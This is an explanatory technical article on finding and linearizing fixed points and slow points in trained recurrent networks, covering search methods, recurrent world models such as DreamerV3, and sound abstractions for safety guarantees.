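# Fixed-point and linearization analysis of trained recurrent networks

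## Recurrent networks as dynamical systems

A recurrent neural network is a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. At every step the network combines the hidden state h with the current input x and computes a new hidden state h'. The same function, the update map F, does this each time, so the whole computation amounts to applying one rule over and over:

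h' = F(h, x)

In the simplest networks, F multiplies h by a weight matrix, adds a weighted copy of the input and a constant, and applies to each entry a squashing function such as tanh, which keeps every value between −1 and 1. A separate readout turns the hidden state into the network's output.

Mathematicians call a state together with a rule for changing it a dynamical system. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, define the state of such a system as the variables that, with the present input, determine its future without any need for the past history. For a recurrent network this means that whatever the network has kept of earlier inputs is in h and nowhere else. (Some networks, including many in computational neuroscience, run in continuous time. There the rule gives a velocity, dh/dt = G(h, x), in place of a next state.)

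Training sets the network's weights. It starts with random weights, runs the network on example sequences and measures the error, which is how far the outputs are from the desired ones. An algorithm called backpropagation through time then treats the run as a chain of steps, works backwards along it to find how a small change in each weight would change the error, and adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces it. This cycle repeats until the outputs are good enough.

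After training, we know a network's weights but not how it performs its task. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2013) point out that training specifies what function the network performs but not how, and they contrast such networks with older models that researchers built around a mechanism they already had in mind. The weights determine each next state h' from the current state h. It is much harder to tell from them where the network will be after a thousand steps, or whether two nearby states will end up together or far apart, because up to a million recurrent weights affect the answer at once in a network of a thousand units. Sussillo and Barak proposed starting with the network's fixed points, the states where it stops changing.

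### Fixed points and stability

A fixed point is a hidden state h* that the update map leaves unchanged while the input stays constant: F(h*, x) = h*. The constant input is part of the definition, since a different x gives a different set of fixed points. Often the task suggests which input to hold. For a network trained to keep track of a position, *Remapping in a recurrent neural network model of navigation and context inference* sets the velocity and context inputs to zero, because an animal that is not moving should stay where it is on the network's internal map. Where the inputs change only at the start of each phase of a task, *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* treats every phase as a separate dynamical system with fixed points of its own. (Analysts also use slow points, states that move so little per step that they act like fixed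 points over the length of the task.)

Fixed points are useful because the network is nearly linear close to them. If the network starts at h* + δ, where δ is a small disturbance, then after one step the disturbance is approximately Jδ. Here J is the Jacobian of F at h*, the matrix of first derivatives with respect to the state. Replacing F with this linear rule is called linearization. After n steps the linear model gives a disturbance of Jⁿδ, and the eigenvalues of J describe how the disturbance changes. Each eigenvalue λ has a direction v for which Jv = λv, so each step multiplies a disturbance along v by λ. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs, and each pair rotates the disturbance in a plane while scaling it by the absolute value |λ|.

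In discrete time, a disturbance along v decays if |λ| is below 1 and grows if |λ| is above 1, so the fixed point is stable when all eigenvalues lie inside the unit circle. In continuous time, a disturbance evolves as e^(λt), where λ is now an eigenvalue of the Jacobian of the velocity G, so stability requires every eigenvalue to have a negative real part. The two rules are easy to mix up. An eigenvalue of −0.5 means decay under both, but 0.5 means decay in discrete time and growth in continuous time.

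An attractor is a state or set of states that all nearby trajectories approach, and the simplest kind is a stable fixed point. The starting states that lead to an attractor make up its basin of attraction. A fixed point that pushes trajectories away in every direction is a repeller, and one that attracts along some directions and repels along others is a saddle. Sussillo and Barak describe how a saddle with one unstable direction can draw in a large volume of states along its many stable directions and then send them to two different attractors, depending on which side they leave by. A stable limit cycle, a closed loop that the system goes around repeatedly, is also an attractor. *Evolution of Brains and Computers* describes a spiking neuron in these terms: the resting state is an attractor, a spike is a trip around a limit cycle, and a saddle between them separates the disturbances that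 die out from those that make the neuron fire.

### A network with one unit

The smallest network that shows most of this has a single unit and the update map h' = tanh(2h + b), where b is a constant. With b = 0, a fixed point must satisfy h = tanh(2h). Zero is a solution, and plotting both sides shows two more, near +0.9575 and −0.9575. In one dimension the Jacobian is just the slope of the map, 2(1 − tanh²(2h)), which at a fixed point equals 2(1 − h²). That gives 2 at zero and about 0.166 at the outer points, so zero is unstable and the other two are attractors. (The continuous-time version, dh/dt = −h + tanh(2h), has the same fixed points. Its derivatives there are +1 and about −0.834, and the continuous-time rule gives the same verdicts.)

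A unit that starts at h = 0.1 moves through 0.197, 0.375, 0.636, 0.854, 0.936 and 0.954 to 0.957. The first steps nearly double the state because the slope at zero is 2, and each of the last few cuts the remaining distance to the attractor by a factor of about six. Every positive starting state converges to +0.9575 and every negative one to −0.9575, so zero is the boundary between the two basins.

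This unit is a one-bit memory because its state keeps the same sign without a pulse. A pulse added to b for a single step can change the stored sign if it is large enough. From −0.9575, a pulse of 1 moves the state to about −0.72, which is still in the negative basin, so the state returns to −0.9575. A pulse of 3 moves it to about +0.80, and the unit then settles at the positive attractor. The weight of 2 makes this memory possible. With a weight of 0.5, zero would be the only fixed point and any stored value would fade.

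A saddle needs at least two dimensions, so a single unit cannot have one. Adding an independent second unit, g' = 0.5g, makes the origin a saddle. The Jacobian there has eigenvalues 2 along h and 0.5 along g, so the origin repels along h and attracts along g. The boundary between the basins is now the line h = 0 instead of a point.

### What linearization guarantees

The Hartman–Grobman theorem justifies using linear models to study a network near its hyperbolic fixed points. A fixed point is hyperbolic if no eigenvalue of its Jacobian lies on the unit circle or, in continuous time, has zero real part. In some neighbourhood of such a point, a continuous change of coordinates with a continuous inverse turns the trajectories of the nonlinear system into those of its linearization. For maps, the standard version of the theorem also assumes that the Jacobian is invertible, so zero eigenvalues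 need separate treatment.

The theorem guarantees less than it may seem to. It doesn't give the size of the neighbourhood. At zero, the linear model of the one-unit network is h' = 2h, which grows from 0.1 to 1.6 in four steps and keeps growing without limit, while the real unit has reached 0.854 and is about to level off. The change of coordinates also need not preserve distances or speeds. Attractors with slopes of 0.166 and 0.9 are equivalent under the theorem, yet in the linear model a disturbance falls below a hundredth of its size in three steps with the first slope and 44 with the second.

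At a fixed point that is not hyperbolic, the linear model can predict the wrong outcome. The map h' = tanh(h) has slope exactly 1 at zero. Under its linearization, h' = h, every state stays where it is, but under the map itself every initial state converges slowly to zero. This limitation is a problem for networks that have to remember something, because a network retains a continuous quantity through an eigenvalue close to 1.

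### Recurrent world models

Some recurrent networks serve as simulators. A world model predicts how an environment responds to actions, and an agent can use one to plan, or practise inside it instead of in the real world. A rollout is a trajectory that the world model generates from its own predictions, without new observations. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) draws this distinction between rollouts and the sequences an agent collects in the real environment.

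The best-known recurrent design is the recurrent state-space model, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* and which the first three generations of the Dreamer agents use. It splits the state into a deterministic part h and a random part z. A purely deterministic network, they argued, cannot represent several possible futures, and a planner easily exploits its errors. A purely random one has trouble remembering anything for more than a few steps. With a for the action and o for the observation, the core of the model is:

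- h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), the recurrent update
- z_t drawn from q(z | h_t, o_t), when there is an observation
- z_t drawn from p(z | h_t), in a rollout

At each step of a rollout, the agent's policy uses h and z to pick an action, the recurrent update computes the next h, and the model samples the next z from its own prediction. Smaller networks predict the expected reward and whether the episode continues. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, in which the agent learns its behaviour from 16-step rollouts. Its recurrent update is a gated recurrent unit, a network with learned gates that control how much of the old state to keep. It has between 1,024 and 12,288 units, depending on model size.

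For fixed-point analysis, z and a together serve as the input x. One can hold both constant and look for states that f leaves unchanged, but in a real rollout they vary. In DreamerV3, z is a set of choices among discrete codes, and the model mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into the predicted probabilities so that they can never become deterministic. In the 200-million-parameter model, each choice is among 64 codes, so every code has a probability of at least about 1 in 6,400 at every step, however low a probability the trained network assigns it.

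The recurrent state-space model is still in use, though it is no longer the only design. *DWMP (2026)* builds on it to predict depth images for a humanoid robot crossing obstacles. In *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte (2026) tested DreamerV3 alongside two other world models, one with a transformer and one with a structured state-space layer. Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), uses a transformer for its dynamics, so an analysis of the recurrent state-space model does not carry over to it directly.

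### Explanation and sound abstraction

A reduced model is a simpler dynamical system meant to behave like the network, such as a few fixed points with a linear model around each. People want reduced models for two purposes, with very different standards for each.

In neuroscience, the purpose of the analysis is to explain how a network works, and a good explanation can omit rare behaviour. For example, a good explanation of the one-unit network is that the unit has two stable states and a strong enough pulse moves it from one to the other. This is approximate and leaves out what happens near zero, but it captures how the unit works.

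A safety proof cannot ignore rare behaviour, because that may be the dangerous part. It needs a sound abstraction, which is a reduced model that provably covers everything the network can do in a stated region. Each abstract state stands for a set of network states, and whenever the network can step from h to h', the reduced model must allow a matching step from any abstract state that covers h to one that covers h'. Extra behaviour in the reduced model makes it less precise, but the proof is invalid only if behaviour is missing. Approximate bisimulation is a related notion that bounds the distance between the two systems' outputs.

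Suppose noise of at most 0.05 disturbs the one-unit network at each step. A sound abstraction can have three states: "high" for h ≥ 0.1, "low" for h ≤ −0.1, and "middle" for the rest. From anywhere in "high" the next value is at least tanh(0.2) − 0.05, or about 0.147, so "high" leads only to "high", and by symmetry "low" leads only to "low". "Middle" may lead to any of the three. This abstraction gives less information about speeds and exact values than the linear models do, but it proves that a bit stored in "high" will never flip under this noise. The two-state explanation doesn't prove this, even if it is accurate on every run observed so far.

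The demand for models of this sort comes partly from AI safety. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that a high-stakes AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that checks the system against both. They include the world model because a proof without one can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs, while harm depends on outcomes. They also want people to be able to understand and audit the model. They rank world models from Level 0 to Level 5. A trained black-box simulator is at Level 1, and a newly trained recurrent world model would seem to belong there too. Level 4 requires models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws.

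A sound abstraction of the network could support a proof about the network, such as that the ball never vanishes in some region of its state space, but not about the physics the network models. In practice, the model and the real game can differ greatly. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, froze the world models of five trained agents and examined them separately. In DreamerV3's rollouts, the ball sometimes disappeared. A new policy trained entirely inside that frozen model scored −20.9 in the real game, where the original agent scored −5.5 and the worst possible score is −21. They trained only one copy of each agent, and DreamerV3 was already a weak Pong player. However, scores fell further for the other four agents, and policies trained in DreamerV3's frozen model did worse than the original agent in 23 of 26 Atari games. A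 proof that a policy wins inside the model would therefore be no better a guide to the real game than the model is.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a guarantee holds only relative to its world model, but reply that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1%, this bound is about 85% for a 16-step rollout and about 0.004% for a thousand steps.

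## Numerical search for fixed points and slow points

A graph of tanh(2h) against h shows all three fixed points of the one-unit network, but a network with a thousand units has too many dimensions to graph this way. Running a network forward until it settles finds attractors, and running it backward finds repellers. Sussillo and Barak point out that neither finds saddles, because a trajectory that passes near a saddle moves away from it whether time runs forward or backward. Their method finds all three kinds of fixed point by treating the search as a minimization problem.

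### Minimizing the speed

Let G(h) be the network's motion at h with the input held constant. In continuous time this is the velocity, and in discrete time it is the step F(h, x) − h. Sussillo and Barak define

q(h) = ½ |G(h)|²

which is half the squared length of the motion. It is zero at fixed points and positive everywhere else. An optimizer that moves downhill on q therefore moves towards states where the network is slow, whether or not the network itself would ever go there.

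The gradient of q is G′ᵀG, where G′ is the Jacobian of the motion (in discrete time, G′ = J − I, with I the identity matrix). In the one-unit network with b = 0, q has peaks at h = ±0.4407, where the slope of the update map is 1. A downhill search that starts between the peaks ends at the unstable fixed point at 0, and one that starts outside them ends at the attractor on that side. For example, a search from 0.2 goes to 0, although the unit itself goes from 0.2 to +0.9575 when the network runs.

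Gradient descent can be slow when q is much steeper in some directions than in others. Faster optimizers also use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of q. Sussillo and Barak use the Gauss–Newton approximation to it, G′ᵀG′, which needs only first derivatives of the network. The part they leave out is proportional to the motion, so the approximation improves as the search gets close to a fixed point. Each step s then solves G′ᵀG′s = −G′ᵀG. From 0.2, the first two steps in the one-unit network go to −0.053 and +0.0008. (In practice, optimizers shorten any step that would fail to lower q.)

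An optimizer stops where the gradient is zero, and this can happen in three ways:

- The motion G is zero. The state is a fixed point and q has its lowest possible value.
- The whole matrix G′ is zero. The state may then be a local minimum of q, depending on the second derivatives of the network.
- Neither is zero, but G′ᵀ maps the motion to zero.

Sussillo and Barak find the last case the most common source of false minima in recurrent networks. In many dimensions, this condition is much weaker than requiring an all-zero Jacobian. A search can therefore stop at a state that is not a fixed point, and this can be detected only by checking the value of q there.

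### From starting states to a list of points

A complete search has six steps:

1. Choose an input and hold it constant. Sussillo and Barak used zero for tasks with brief input pulses, and the actual input for a network whose constant input sets the frequency of a sine wave.
2. Run the network on its task and pick starting states at random from its trajectories.
3. Minimize q from each start.
4. Check the final q. Sussillo and Barak call an end state a fixed point if q is about as small as the optimizer's tolerance, which they set to 10⁻³⁰ for a network that stores three bits.
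5. Merge end states that are so close together that they are probably the same point.
6. Compute the Jacobian at each remaining point and use its eigenvalues to classify the point as an attractor, a repeller or a saddle.

For the 1,000-unit three-bit memory network, searches from 600 starting states led to 26 distinct fixed points. Later studies often use more starting states. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) describes searches from 10,000, and Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024) used more than 25,000 in *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*. Starting from the network's own trajectories makes sense when the goal is to explain the network, because it concentrates the search on the states the network uses.

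The first implementations used derivatives that researchers had worked out by hand for one architecture. Golub and Sussillo (2018) released *FixedPointFinder*, a toolbox that computes the derivatives by automatic differentiation, in which software applies the chain rule to each operation in a program, so the same code works for gated networks and custom designs. According to the README on Ecosyste.ms' *FixedPointFinder* page, the user supplies the network, the starting states and either one input for all the states or one for each. The toolbox returns the points it found, their Jacobians and a record of the optimization. It once had a test suite that compared its results with known fixed points, but package upgrades in 2022 and 2023 broke the tests.

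A typical search involves many small choices. In the source code of rnntoolkit, a library with its own FixedPointFinder class, the search by default uses single precision and runs for at most 5,000 iterations. It stops earlier if every start has either reached a q below 10⁻¹² or stopped improving. It therefore also returns points from starts that got stuck at a higher q, and the user has to identify them. The code treats points as duplicates if they agree to within a tolerance of 0.001. It also discards points that are far from the starting states, even if they are valid fixed points.

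### Ghosts and slow points

Some of the false minima are useful. Sussillo and Barak give an example with two variables and a parameter a:

dx₁/dt = x₂ − (x₁² + ¼ + a)

dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂

At a fixed point, x₂ = x₁ and (x₁ − ½)² = −a. When a = −0.3, there are two fixed points, an attractor near (1.05, 1.05) and a saddle near (−0.05, −0.05). As a rises, they approach each other and merge at (½, ½) when a = 0. There are no fixed points when a is positive.

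But q still has a local minimum, at (½, ½ + a/2). The velocity there is (−a/2, −a/2), so q = a²/4, and the Jacobian has rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1). This matrix is symmetric and maps the velocity to zero, so the gradient of q is zero even though the velocity is not. Sussillo and Barak call such a point a ghost. The Jacobian has eigenvalue −2 along the direction (1, −1) and 0 along (1, 1). (The paper gives the first eigenvalue as −√2, but for this matrix it is −2.) Nearby trajectories quickly approach the diagonal and then drift slowly along it.

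If s is the distance from the ghost along the diagonal, measured as the change in each coordinate, then each coordinate drifts at a speed of approximately (a + s²)/2. Integrating this gives a total passage time of about 2π/√a, which is about 63 time units for a = 0.01 and 630 for a = 0.0001. For a task that lasts 30 time units, the ghost at a = 0.0001 is effectively a fixed point, although every trajectory eventually leaves it.

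A ghost also appears in the one-unit network when b rises past about 0.533, as the negative attractor merges with the unstable point and both disappear. With b = 0.543, a unit that starts at −0.9575 takes about 35 steps to become positive, compared with three when b = 1, because it has to pass the ghost near −0.71.

A ghost is one kind of slow point. To decide where a linear model might be useful, Sussillo and Barak expand the motion around a state h:

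G(h + δ) = G(h) + G′δ + ½δG″δ + …

They want the linear term to be larger than both of its neighbours:

|G′δ| > |G(h)|

|G′δ| > |½δG″δ|

The first inequality sets a minimum size for the disturbance δ, and the second sets a maximum. At a fixed point G(h) = 0, so there is normally no minimum. At a slow point, a disturbance must be between these limits to satisfy both inequalities. In the ghost example, disturbances along (1, −1) satisfy both if their length is between about 0.35a and 4. Along (1, 1) the linear term is zero, so no disturbance satisfies either inequality. The linear term describes how trajectories reach the diagonal, and the constant term produces the drift along it.

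These inequalities help choose candidates, but they do not bound the error because they ignore all higher-order terms. For example, the second derivative is zero at the unstable point of the one-unit network, so both inequalities hold for disturbances of any size. However, the linear model there grows without limit, while the real unit levels off.

Sussillo and Barak collect slow points by stopping each minimization as soon as q falls below a chosen cutoff. They argue that few tasks need unlimited memory, and that with noise a very slow point may be indistinguishable from a fixed one. In a network that had to remember two continuous values, they varied the cutoff from 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻⁴. For one analysis they collected 2,000 slow points with q just below 10⁻¹⁰ and linearized the network around each. They describe this cutoff as a compromise, since a stricter one makes each linear model more accurate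 but a looser one spreads the points over more of the region the network uses. Their strictest search of the same network found two points with q around 10⁻²¹. They call these fixed points but acknowledge that both may be ghosts.

### What a cutoff means

Neither the cutoff nor the definition of q is standard. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, and Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues (2026), in *JEDI*, leave out the factor of ½. *JEDI* fits recurrent networks to simulated and real neural activity, and its cutoffs for the two kinds of data differ by a factor of a million. The documentation of another library, renn, describes its measure of speed as the squared distance between successive states, but the formula it gives includes the ½. The table converts some of these cutoffs into the largest step a network can take at an accepted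 point.

| Source | Quantity | Cutoff | Largest accepted step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues | half the squared step | 10⁻⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Jamkhandi and colleagues, motor cortex recordings | squared step | 10⁻⁹ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Yamaguti and Nakamura | squared step | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| rnntoolkit, default | half the squared step | 10⁻¹² | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Jamkhandi and colleagues, simulated memory task | squared step | 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ |

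The ghost with a = 0.0001 has q = 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, so a search would report it as a fixed point with a cutoff of 10⁻⁸ but not with a cutoff of 10⁻¹⁰.

The factor of ½ matters little next to differences of this size, but the length of a time step can matter much more. In Yamaguti and Nakamura's networks, each unit moves only a fraction of the way to its new value at every step. This fraction, the leak rate, starts at 0.02 and changes during training. It multiplies the motion but does not move the fixed points, so with a leak rate of 0.02 throughout, q is 2,500 times smaller than with a rate of 1. (The points they found had q below 10⁻¹⁸, so the choice of cutoff made no difference.) Numerical precision also limits how small the cutoff can be. In single precision, numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, and an error of that size in one coordinate adds 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ to the squared step,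 so a cutoff of 10⁻¹⁵ makes sense only with double precision.

A point can have a tiny q without being close to a fixed point. If a nearby fixed point h* exists, the distance to it along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is roughly the length of the step divided by |1 − λ|. A cutoff of 10⁻⁸ allows steps of up to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. For a step of that length, the fixed point is less than 2 × 10⁻⁴ away if the eigenvalue is 0.166, as at the attractors of the one-unit network, but 0.14 away if the eigenvalue is 0.999. Networks that store continuous quantities have eigenvalues this close to 1, so their approximate fixed points are the least accurate.

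The same problem affects the count. With an eigenvalue of 0.999, every state within 0.14 of the fixed point along that direction passes the cutoff. If the optimizer stops once it gets below the cutoff, and the software merges only points less than 0.001 apart, the search can report a single fixed point as more than 200 distinct ones. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues found between 7 and 21 points in four networks trained on the same task, and they also call slow points "fixed points". These counts are for a cutoff of 10⁻⁸, and a stricter cutoff could give smaller ones.

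### Following a curve through the fixed points

Searches that start from scattered states have no way of getting from one fixed point to the next. Katz and Reggia (2016), in *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, describe a method that does. Pick a direction c and consider all states where the motion is parallel to it:

G(v) = αc, for some number α

With N units, this gives N equations in N + 1 unknowns (the N entries of v and the scalar α), so the solutions normally form a curve, which Katz and Reggia call a directional fiber. Every fixed point lies on this curve for any choice of the direction c, because α = 0 at a fixed point.

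Another small system from Sussillo and Barak illustrates this: dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂ and dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂. It has a saddle at (0, 0) and attractors at (1, ½) and (−1, −½). For c = (1, 0), dx₂/dt must be zero, so the fiber is the straight line x₂ = x₁/2. Along it, α = (1 − x₁²)x₁/2, which changes sign at x₁ = −1, 0 and 1, so following the line once passes through all three fixed points. For c = (0, 1), the fiber consists of the lines x₁ = 1, x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 0, and there is no single way to continue along it where they cross. The direction c therefore has to satisfy certain regularity conditions.

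Fibers also distinguish ghosts from fixed points. In the ghost example with c = (1, 0), the fiber is the line x₂ = x₁ and α = −(x₁ − ½)² − a. When a is negative, α changes sign twice, but when a is positive, however small, α peaks at −a without reaching zero.

To move along the curve, the algorithm takes a step of length θ in the tangent direction and uses Newton's method to return to the curve. A long step could land on a different part of the curve. Katz and Reggia prove that this can't happen if θ stays below a limit they calculate at each point, provided the weight matrix is invertible and the curve is regular there. Newton's method then converges to the same state a continuous walk would have reached, and the walk never accidentally reverses. Their proof is for networks with tanh units and no constant input.

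They also replace the arbitrary cutoff with a test based on rounding errors. For each coordinate, they estimate the largest rounding error possible in the calculated motion. They reject the point if the calculated motion is larger than this estimate, and otherwise accept it as possibly fixed. The estimate includes a constant for tanh that they got by sampling 65,536 values, so it is not fully proved. They count two accepted points as the same if every coordinate differs by less than 2⁻²¹ (about 5 × 10⁻⁷).

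Katz and Reggia compared their fiber method with an existing solver that finds both fixed points and slow points. On one network with 64 units, the fiber method found 694 fixed points that the other solver missed, and the other solver found 476 that the fiber method missed. They checked whether wrongly rejected points could explain the difference between these numbers, and at most 86 points were in doubt. The network therefore has at least 1,170 fixed points, and there may be more that both methods missed. The theorem guarantees each step along the curve, but the fiber method can still miss fixed points because a fiber can consist of several separate pieces and a walk stays on the piece where it began.

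Other searches have also missed fixed points where the true number is known. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) reports that an approximate search generally missed some of the 17 fixed points that an exact method found with the same number of matrix inversions.

So failing to find a fixed point is not evidence that there is none. Adding starts helps only if they come from new regions of state space. If all recorded trajectories of the one-unit network stay above 0.45, every downhill search from them ends at +0.9575, and more starts from these trajectories will not reveal the attractor at −0.9575. For each of two rhythms, Yamaguti and Nakamura started six searches close to the average activity, and all six converged to one point. They conclude only that this point is probably isolated in its neighbourhood, because six nearby starts cannot support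 a stronger claim.

Missing a point that the network never goes near may not matter for an explanation. A sound abstraction, however, has to cover every state in its region, including those around any attractor that the search missed. A prover can still use a list of numerical fixed points to decide where to look, but needs other methods to show that each point exists and that none is missing.

### Training a linear model alongside the network

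Turning a list of fixed points into a reduced model also requires a rule for choosing which linear model to use in each part of state space. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, found that models that simply use the nearest fixed point accumulate so much error that their trajectories diverge from the network's. They solved this by training the network and a linear model together.

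The linear model has its own state ĥ. At each step a second network, with two layers that each have as many units as the recurrent network, takes the previous state and outputs an expansion point e. The model then updates its state by

ĥ_t = e + J(ĥ_{t−1} − e) + B(x_t − x*)

J and B are the recurrent network's Jacobians at the expansion point e with respect to the state and the input, respectively, and x* is a reference input such as zero. The model is linear around any one e, but e can change at every step and vary continuously.

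The training loss has four terms. The first two are the task errors of the network and the linear model. The third is the network's squared motion at each expansion point, which equals 2q and pushes the expansion points towards fixed points. The fourth is the squared distance between ĥ and the network's state. In the three-bit memory task, Smith and colleagues weighted the fixed-point term by 100, the distance term by 10, and the task errors by 3 and 1.

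They compared this with the nearest-point rule on a normally trained network. To keep the nearest-point model from diverging, they reset it to the network's true state at every step. The jointly trained model ran without resets for whole trials of 25 steps, but still had a much lower average error on both the memory task and a task that required adding up one of two noisy inputs.

The two models were approximating different networks, though. Joint training hardly changed the solution in the adding task, but it changed it in the memory task. There, the normally trained network had stable fixed points with saddles between them, while the jointly trained one had eight points with some eigenvalues very close to 1. The saddles also disappeared when Smith and colleagues started joint training from the normal network's weights. The method therefore produces a network that is easier to describe,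 but it may not faithfully describe an existing one. A search with a looser tolerance found more slow points between the eight, which the linear model doesn't use.

Training a new world model that is easier to analyse may be acceptable for a safety case. But the loss only makes the distance between the two systems small on average over the training trials, and does not bound that distance in trials that have not been run.

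### What each method returns and costs

| | Minimizing q | Directional fibers | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | fixed and slow points reached from the chosen starts | fixed points on one piece of a curve | an expansion point for every state, and a linear model that runs by itself |
| Works on an existing network | yes, if it is differentiable | yes, with the step guarantee for tanh networks | only by training it further |
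| Main cost for N units | about N² operations per gradient, or N³ per Gauss–Newton step, for every start | about N³ operations per step, along a curve of unknown length | a longer training run |
| Network sizes in the tests above | up to 1,000 units | up to 64 | up to 128 |

Minimizing q is the only one of the three methods with a clear way to scale to current recurrent world models. For the largest version of DreamerV3, with 12,288 recurrent units, the Jacobian has 151 million entries and takes about 0.6 gigabytes in single precision. Computing it at a few hundred points is practical. The inputs are a bigger obstacle, because each combination of the random state z and the action has its own fixed points and needs a separate search.

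## What fixed points have explained in trained networks

A fixed-point search returns a list of points and Jacobians. Researchers have used three kinds of evidence to show that such a list explains how a network performs its task. The weakest is correlation, where the points lie near the network's trajectories in an arrangement that makes sense for the task. Another is intervention, where the researcher changes the input, state or weights and checks whether the effect matches the one predicted from the fixed points. The third is replacement, where the researcher runs the reduced model in place of the network and compares the results. A sound abstraction would have to pass the replacement test on every state and input in its region.

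### Memory and oscillation

Sussillo and Barak's three-bit memory network has three inputs and three outputs. Pulses of +1 or −1 arrive at random times, and each output must hold the sign of the last pulse on its own input, regardless of the other two. The search found 26 fixed points. Eight are attractors, one for each possible combination of the three bits. Another 16 are saddles with one unstable direction, and trajectories that start just off these saddles lead to the attractors. The last two points have four unstable directions each and no obvious role in the task.

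To go beyond correlation and test what a saddle does, Sussillo and Barak took one of the 24 possible one-bit changes, from (−1, −1, −1) to (+1, −1, −1), and raised the size of the input pulse in small steps from 0 to its normal value of 1. As the pulse grew, the network passed closer to the saddle before returning to the old memory. Above a certain pulse size, it went on to the new memory instead. The one-unit network behaves the same way at its unstable point. From a state of −0.9575, the unit needs a pulse above 1.915 to flip the stored sign. A pulse of 1.9 leaves the state at −0.015, and the unit then takes six steps to get back past −0.7.

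The second network, with 200 units, turns a constant input into a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies. Each input has a fixed point in the middle of the loop that the network's state follows. The four slowest waves also have a second fixed point outside the loop, which Sussillo and Barak set aside. Each central point has two unstable directions, with a pair of complex eigenvalues a ± iω. In continuous time, such a pair rotates a disturbance by ω radians per unit of time, so the linear model predicts a frequency. The predictions agreed closely with the target frequencies for all 51 inputs, even though the network's states stay far from the fixed points. This agreement is stronger evidence than finding fixed points near trajectories, because the predicted frequencies could have been wrong. The linear model doesn't predict the wave's amplitude, because a is positive and the model's oscillation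 keeps growing.

The third network has 100 units and outputs the average of the last two pulses, which can have any size, so it must store two continuous quantities. Its slow points form a two-dimensional sheet. At each point, two eigenvalues are close to zero, the continuous-time equivalent of 1, and disturbances in all other directions decay quickly. The state drifts along the sheet over 1,000 seconds, but a typical trial lasts about 30. Sussillo and Barak then added random noise to the recurrent weights. The sheet stayed in roughly the same place, but motion on it became faster and the output drifted, as expected if the sheet holds the memory. However, the noise changed all the recurrent weights at once, so this experiment does not isolate the sheet as the cause of the output drift.

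### Reading sentences

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, studied networks that read a review one word at a time and then classify it as positive or negative. With the input set to zero, they found about 500 approximate fixed points in each network, spread along a curve. Linearizing the network around a fixed point gives a set of modes, each with an eigenvalue λ. A mode's time constant, 1/|ln|λ||, is the number of words after which a disturbance along it has shrunk to about 37% of its size. In a network trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 words (an eigenvalue of about 0.999), and the next two had time constants of about 100 words. The average review has about 175 words, so only a few modes can carry information from beginning to end.

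Two eigenvectors describe what a word does to the slowest mode. The left eigenvector ℓ measures how much of a disturbance enters the mode, and the right eigenvector r is the direction in which that part remains. If B is the Jacobian with respect to the input, a word x has a lasting effect of about

r (ℓᵀBx)

ℓᵀBx was large in magnitude for positive and negative words, with opposite signs, and close to zero for neutral ones. The direction r pointed along the curve of fixed points. In effect, the network keeps a running total of positive and negative words. Most of this evidence is correlational, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues also cut off the input at randomly chosen states. The network nearly came to rest within a few steps, as expected under their explanation.

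A running total ignores word order, so it cannot explain how a network processes "not bad". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* examines how a gated recurrent unit (GRU) network handles such phrases. Shuffling the words of the test reviews lowered the network's accuracy by about 4%, so word order matters. Words such as "not" and "extremely" push the state off the line, and it returns over the next 5 to 10 words. B changes while the state is off the line, so the next word has a different effect. Two dimensions account for 96.2% of the variation in these excursions. The excursions are hard to see in the usual plots, which show only the two directions in which the network's activity varies most.

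At every step, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the part of the state in the few dimensions used by modifier words such as "not" and "extremely". This intervention was more precise than the noise Sussillo and Barak added to their network's weights. The network stopped responding to the modifiers but still added up the effects of ordinary words, and its accuracy fell about as much as when they shuffled the words in the reviews. Removing the same number of random dimensions made almost no difference.

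In intent detection, where a network sorts requests to a voice assistant into categories, the fixed points match the categories less well. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues used a data set with seven categories. The states at the ends of sentences formed seven clusters, but their four networks had only three to five attractors each, depending on the network's type and size, so at least two categories had no attractor of their own. One possible reason is that the network has to be in the right region when the sentence ends but doesn't have to stay there.

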